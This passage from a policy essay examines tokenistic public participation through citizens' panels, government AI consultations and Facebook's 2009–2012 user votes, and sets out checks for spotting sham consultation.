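| 4. Consultation | Give opinions in surveys, meetings and hearings | Tokenism |
| 3. Informing | Hear what officials plan | Tokenism |
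| 2. Therapy | Attend sessions meant to correct their attitudes | Non-participation |
| 1. Manipulation | Sit on committees that endorse officials' plans | Non-participation |

On this ladder, almost every citizens' assembly is tokenistic, because assemblies usually only advise. South Korea's reactor panel would be on the fifth rung, even though the president followed its advice and gave up a campaign promise. Formal power is therefore too strict a test. A better test is whether participation has a real chance of changing the decision.

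Officials kept the final say in two of Arnstein's examples, but residents changed the plan in only one of them. At a meeting in New Haven, officials asked residents to vote on a funding proposal that residents had not helped write. One question was whether they favoured a health clinic, which few people would oppose. In Denver, planners wanted to offer consumer education because local shops overcharged. Residents explained that the shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, so the planners dropped the classes and agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

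### When having a say makes people angrier

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Robert Folger studied people who worked for pay that someone else divided unfairly. Only some of them could comment on the division. Having a say often made people more satisfied, but in some conditions it left them less satisfied than people who had no say. Researchers call this reversal the frustration effect. It tended to appear when the pay stayed unfair after people objected, or when they learned that a peer also thought it unfair.

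Tokenistic participation may disappoint people partly because it gives them false hope. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, found that having voice makes people think they will get what they want. They are then more disappointed if they don't.

People may also retaliate when they are consulted and then ignored. Corgnet and Hernán González (2014), in *Don't Ask Me If You Will Not Listen*, ran a game in which one player could ask another which option they preferred for the final stage. Asking helped if the first player then followed the other's choice. Players who were asked and then ignored felt more negative emotions and transferred little money. Even so, most players who asked were reluctant to change their minds. The game is far removed from public policy, but unlike most studies of acceptance, it measured how people behaved when making real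 choices.

A lack of influence isn't enough to cause frustration. In the experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, letting participants speak only after the decision still made the process seem fairer to them, probably because nobody had led them to expect any influence. The risk of frustration seems greatest when an authority raises people's hopes and then visibly ignores them.

Suppose a ministry invites comments on the proposed ban on AI-written attack code, and Marta spends a weekend drafting an exemption for licensed testers. Two weeks later the ministry publishes the ban unchanged. She finds on a professional forum that dozens of other testers proposed the same exemption and that none got an answer. She might have minded the ban less if the ministry had announced it without asking for comments.

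Anger after a consultation doesn't prove that it was a sham, though. Van den Bos and colleagues, in *Sometimes Unfair Procedures Have Nice Aspects*, argue that people who get a bad result look for something to blame. An unfair process gives them an excuse, so they may react worse to losing after a fair one. Marta can blame the ministry if it ignored her comment, but if a well-run panel listened to her for an hour and then rejected the exemption, she may have to consider that her case was weak.

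### Two panels on technology

Critics have called two mini-publics in Brussels tokenistic. In 2023, the European Commission brought together 150 EU citizens for three weekends to discuss virtual worlds, the simulated environments that some companies call the metaverse. In 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU, its foreign ministry brought together 60 Belgians, also for three weekends, to discuss AI.

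For *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) attended every session of both panels. They call the panels "citizenwashing", meaning that an authority creates the impression of involving the public without seriously considering what people say. In their view, the panels built support for existing policies that large technology companies had shaped. They base this on how the organisers framed the subject and ran the process, and on what came out of it.

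The Commission asked its panel what should guide the creation of "desirable and fair virtual worlds". The question let members say how companies should develop virtual worlds, but not whether they should. An equivalent question about AI would ask how to release more capable models responsibly, and someone who wanted a deployment pause would have no way to answer it.

The Belgian panel is the clearest example of a problem with the process. The organisers thought members were too critical of AI in the early sessions, so they changed the line-up of experts for the last session to "re-balance" the discussion. According to Petit and Oleart, none of the earlier experts had attacked AI directly. The panel heard from more than 40 experts, mostly from research, consulting and business, but none from trade unions or digital rights groups.

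The virtual worlds panel made 23 recommendations. Only one mentioned binding legislation, and only one mentioned penalties for companies, as a second choice after rewards. The Commission published its strategy on virtual worlds three months later. It acknowledged the panel but mostly kept the recommendations separate from the strategy, drawing on them where they supported its own arguments.

Petit and Oleart drew on field notes, conversations, interviews with organisers and the panels' documents. These methods can reveal that an organiser has changed the speakers, which a survey would miss. But they can't show what members would have recommended if they had been asked a different question or heard different experts. The Swiss assembly on AI also proposed few restrictions, so the panels' members may have preferred incentives. Petit and Oleart acknowledge that their reading is partly subjective,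 and in Belgium they could observe only the French-speaking working groups. They didn't survey the wider public, so their study contains no evidence on whether the panels made any policy more or less acceptable.

The organisers have a reasonable defence. They never said the panels would decide anything. The Commission wanted its panel to inform its policymaking, and the Belgian organisers described theirs as a source of inspiration and a "message to society". A group that meets for three weekends needs a limited question, as Petit and Oleart accept. Organisers are also responsible for balance, so they could say they changed the experts to correct a slant. The foreign ministry guaranteed that it would pass the Belgian members' work on to politicians, and the Commission held a feedback event for its panel members the following year.

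This is a good answer to the charge of deceiving the members, but it also implies that they had little power. The EU's institutions agreed on the AI Act on December 9, 2023, and the Belgian panel first met on February 24, 2024. Its members could still hope to influence broad EU priorities for the next five years, but they were too late to affect the EU's main law on AI. A panel that met afterwards would give an opponent of the Act no reason to accept it.

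### Consultations in three countries

Governments consult the public on AI far more often through written comments than through panels. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three such consultations. The United States asked whether and how to manage the risks of open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. Colombia asked about a national plan for ethical AI, and Australia asked about a discussion paper on responsible AI.

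| | United States, 2024 | Colombia, 2024 | Australia, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Responses per million people (approximate) | 1 | 1.4 | 19 |
| Largest groups | Individuals (74%), firms (9%) | Academics (58%), private sector (25%) | Individuals (36%), firms (24%), among the 447 published |
| Time to comment | 5 weeks | 9 days | 9 weeks |
| Documented effect | None | General claim that comments improved the plan | Temporary expert group and replies to some submissions |

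The governments made it hard for ordinary people to take part. The American notice had 9 main questions and 52 sub-questions. Colombia released its draft two days before the consultation opened but didn't attach it to the call for comments, and one respondent had trouble finding it. The ministry published the final plan six days after comments closed. The plan kept the draft's structure and didn't show which parts had changed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had carefully analysed the comments and used the relevant ones.

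The American consultation is the closest of the three to a restrictive AI rule, because the government was considering whether to limit the release of open-weight models. Marta might care about this, since a downloaded model could still write her attack code. Many anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models, and in July 2024 the agency in charge advised against restricting them for the time being. The commenters got what they wanted, but the agency's report didn't show that they had influenced the result, and officials might have reached the same conclusion without them.

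Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the governments was truly responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, which held 11 roundtables and a virtual town hall with 345 participants, published a summary of what it had heard, answered particular submissions, and created an expert advisory group after people asked for specialist oversight. But an advisory group that lasted less than a year is a small change, and nobody measured whether it made people more willing to accept later rules.

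Most people expect little from public consultations. Aaronson and Moreno cite a survey of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which an average of 32% thought their government would probably adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. Switzerland and Finland were the only countries where a majority expected their government to respond to public feedback, according to the OECD's *Political efficacy*. Low expectations could limit the frustration effect, because people who never hoped to be heard would be less disappointed if they were ignored. Low expectations could also stop a sincere consultation from doing much good.

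### Facebook's user votes

Facebook went further than any of these governments by promising its users binding votes. In 2009, after protests over a change to its terms of use, it gave them a vote on new rules. Later changes would also go to a vote if they attracted more than 7,000 comments, as Reason (2012) describes. A vote would bind the company only if at least 30% of active users took part.

| Vote | Votes cast | Turnout | Votes needed to bind Facebook | What voters chose | What Facebook did |
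|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Over 600,000 | 0.32% | About 60 million | New rules (about 75%) | Adopted the new rules |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 0.04% | About 270 million | Old rules (87%) | Adopted the new rules |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 0.07% | About 300 million | Old rules (88%) | Adopted the new rules and ended the votes |

Facebook enforced the turnout threshold for its user votes only when users disagreed with the company. In the first vote, most voters backed Facebook's proposal. Turnout was about a hundredth of what the rules required, but Facebook said it would ignore the threshold and treat the result as valid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). In June 2012, voters rejected the company's proposal, and Facebook applied the threshold and adopted the changes anyway, as its statement in the Benton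 Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* explains.

Facebook knew after the first vote that 30% turnout was far out of reach. Raphael, in *Facebook's Terms and the Future*, quotes a company representative who said Facebook would consider lowering the threshold, but it was still 30% in 2012. Even before the first result, researchers had called the exercise "democracy theatre", according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*.

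The last vote was on new rules that abolished the votes and made it easier to combine users' data with that of companies Facebook owned, such as Instagram. Facebook argued that the system rewarded the number of comments over their quality, according to DW's *Facebook in the firing line*. Schrage (2012) writes in *Our Site Governance Vote* that the company had told users about the vote by email and in their news feeds, and that less than 1% of them voted.

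Facebook's concern about turnout was reasonable. The 589,141 people who voted to keep the old rules were about 0.06% of its users, and because they had chosen to vote, they may not have been representative of the rest. But the company could have solved this problem and still given users a real say by choosing a few hundred of them by lot, paying them for their time and promising to follow their decision.

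The disputed Facebook rules concerned privacy and governance, not AI. Nobody seems to have measured how willing the losing voters were to accept the result. Most people kept using Facebook, but that is weak evidence of acceptance because leaving would have cut them off from their friends.

### How likely is a backlash?

The best evidence that tokenism does harm comes from van Dijk and Lefevere's Belgian survey experiment with 3,102 people. Compared with ordinary decisions by elected representatives, mini-publics tended to raise political support when the government fully adopted their recommendations and to lower it when the government didn't.

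In the Irish experiment on basic income, overruling the assembly removed most of the gain in losers' acceptance, but there was no sign of further harm. The two studies measured different things, and people may think less of a government that ignores its own assembly but be just as willing to live with the particular decision. Also, in some versions of the Irish story, voters made the decision in a referendum, and people may resent being overruled by voters less than by ministers.

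If both results hold for AI, ignoring an assembly on attack code wouldn't make Marta less willing to obey the ban, but it would lower her opinion of the government. The government might then find it harder to introduce a compute limit the following year.

Whether to hold an assembly therefore depends on how likely the government is to follow its advice. Suppose following the advice raises losers' acceptance by 0.58 points, as in Ireland, and ignoring it lowers their acceptance by 0.5 points (an invented figure). If *p* is the chance that the government follows the advice, the expected gain is 0.58*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*). This is positive only if *p* is above 0.5 / 1.08, or about 46%. The French government adopted far less than 46% of its climate convention's proposals unchanged. If ignoring an assembly does not lower acceptance, however, the expected gain is positive whenever *p* is above zero.

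People who took part may react more strongly than people who only heard about the process. Members of the French convention, for example, rated the government's response very poorly. An ordinary mini-public has too few participants to affect average acceptance, but journalists are likely to ask them what they think, and the wider public could learn from their answers that the government ignored them.

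### Listening and explaining

A government can't always do what participants ask, especially when they disagree with one another, but it can still show them that it paid attention. In *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction*, Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson (2017) tested whether this helps. They had 975 Swedish adults read about a proposal to let more immigrants stay permanently.

Participants first gave their own view and guessed what most Swedes thought. They then read that politicians had either adopted the proposal or dropped it. In some versions, there had been no significant public debate. In others, politicians said they had closely followed a wide debate, and in some of these versions they had also explained their views. The table shows how each feature affected participants' answers on scales from 0 to 10.

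| | Importance of complying | Trust in the politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Participant got their way | +3.1 | +3.3 |
| Politicians listened | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Politicians listened and explained | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| Decision matched the perceived majority view | −0.1 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |

Listening to participants had more than a third of the effect of giving them the outcome they wanted, which is large for a procedural change. Explaining the decision as well added little. Following the majority made no difference once the analysis accounted for participants' own preferences, so a minister who cites a poll in favour of an AI rule may do little to win over its opponents.

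But the politicians in the story only said that they had listened. Participants had no way to check, and their answers still became more favorable. A government could therefore get some of the benefit from a tokenistic process, as long as people believed it had listened. The debate itself may also explain part of the effect, since the comparison group read that there hadn't been one.

In real disputes, people on the losing side are harder to convince. The researchers also followed 214 parents in a Swedish municipality who had protested against a plan to reorganise local schools. The politicians compromised by reorganising fewer schools, which satisfied 47% of the parents, while 53% still disliked the policy. The satisfied parents became more positive about local democracy, apparently because they believed politicians had paid attention. All the parents had gone through the same process, so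 their views of it probably depended partly on the result.

The dissatisfied parents didn't become noticeably more negative about local democracy, even though they had objected, watched the council help other families and still lost. That is reassuring, but this wasn't a tokenistic process, because the council had clearly responded to the protest.

### Spotting a tokenistic process in advance

Before people give up a weekend to take part in a process, they can check how it will work but not whether the minister is sincere.

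| What to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Is the decision still open? | Officials have already agreed on the law, or have left only days to read the replies |
| Can participants say no? | The question asks how to do something and never whether to do it |
| Who chooses the evidence? | Organisers can replace speakers midway without giving a public reason |
| What has the authority promised? | It offers to be "inspired", with no deadline for a reply and no duty to give reasons |
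| Can the result take effect? | It depends on a turnout that no earlier vote has come close to |

Facebook's votes would have passed most of these checks. The company held them before the changes took effect, let users reject its proposals and put in writing when the results would be binding. The turnout requirement alone was enough to make the votes tokenistic, so a process shouldn't get credit for passing four checks out of five.

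The fourth check is a matter of degree. An authority that keeps full discretion over every proposal, as OpenAI did in its collective alignment exercise, has promised very little. Stating the limits honestly still helps, because it avoids raising false hopes. A researcher quoted in the University of Twente's *Citizen participation does not resolve political mistrust* recommends using participation for clear, meaningful decisions and explaining beforehand what people can and can't influence. For the ban on attack code, a ministry could say that it has settled the ban but that a panel will decide who gets an exemption. Marta would then know that she can't stop the ban but that her weekend might affect who is exempt from it.

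These checks can't detect a promise that the authority will later break. Macron's pledge to pass on the French convention's proposals "without filter" would have done very well on them beforehand. A law could offer more protection by making a panel's recommendation take effect automatically unless parliament voted it down within, say, 60 days. Parliament could still reject Marta's exemption, but she could look up who had voted against it.
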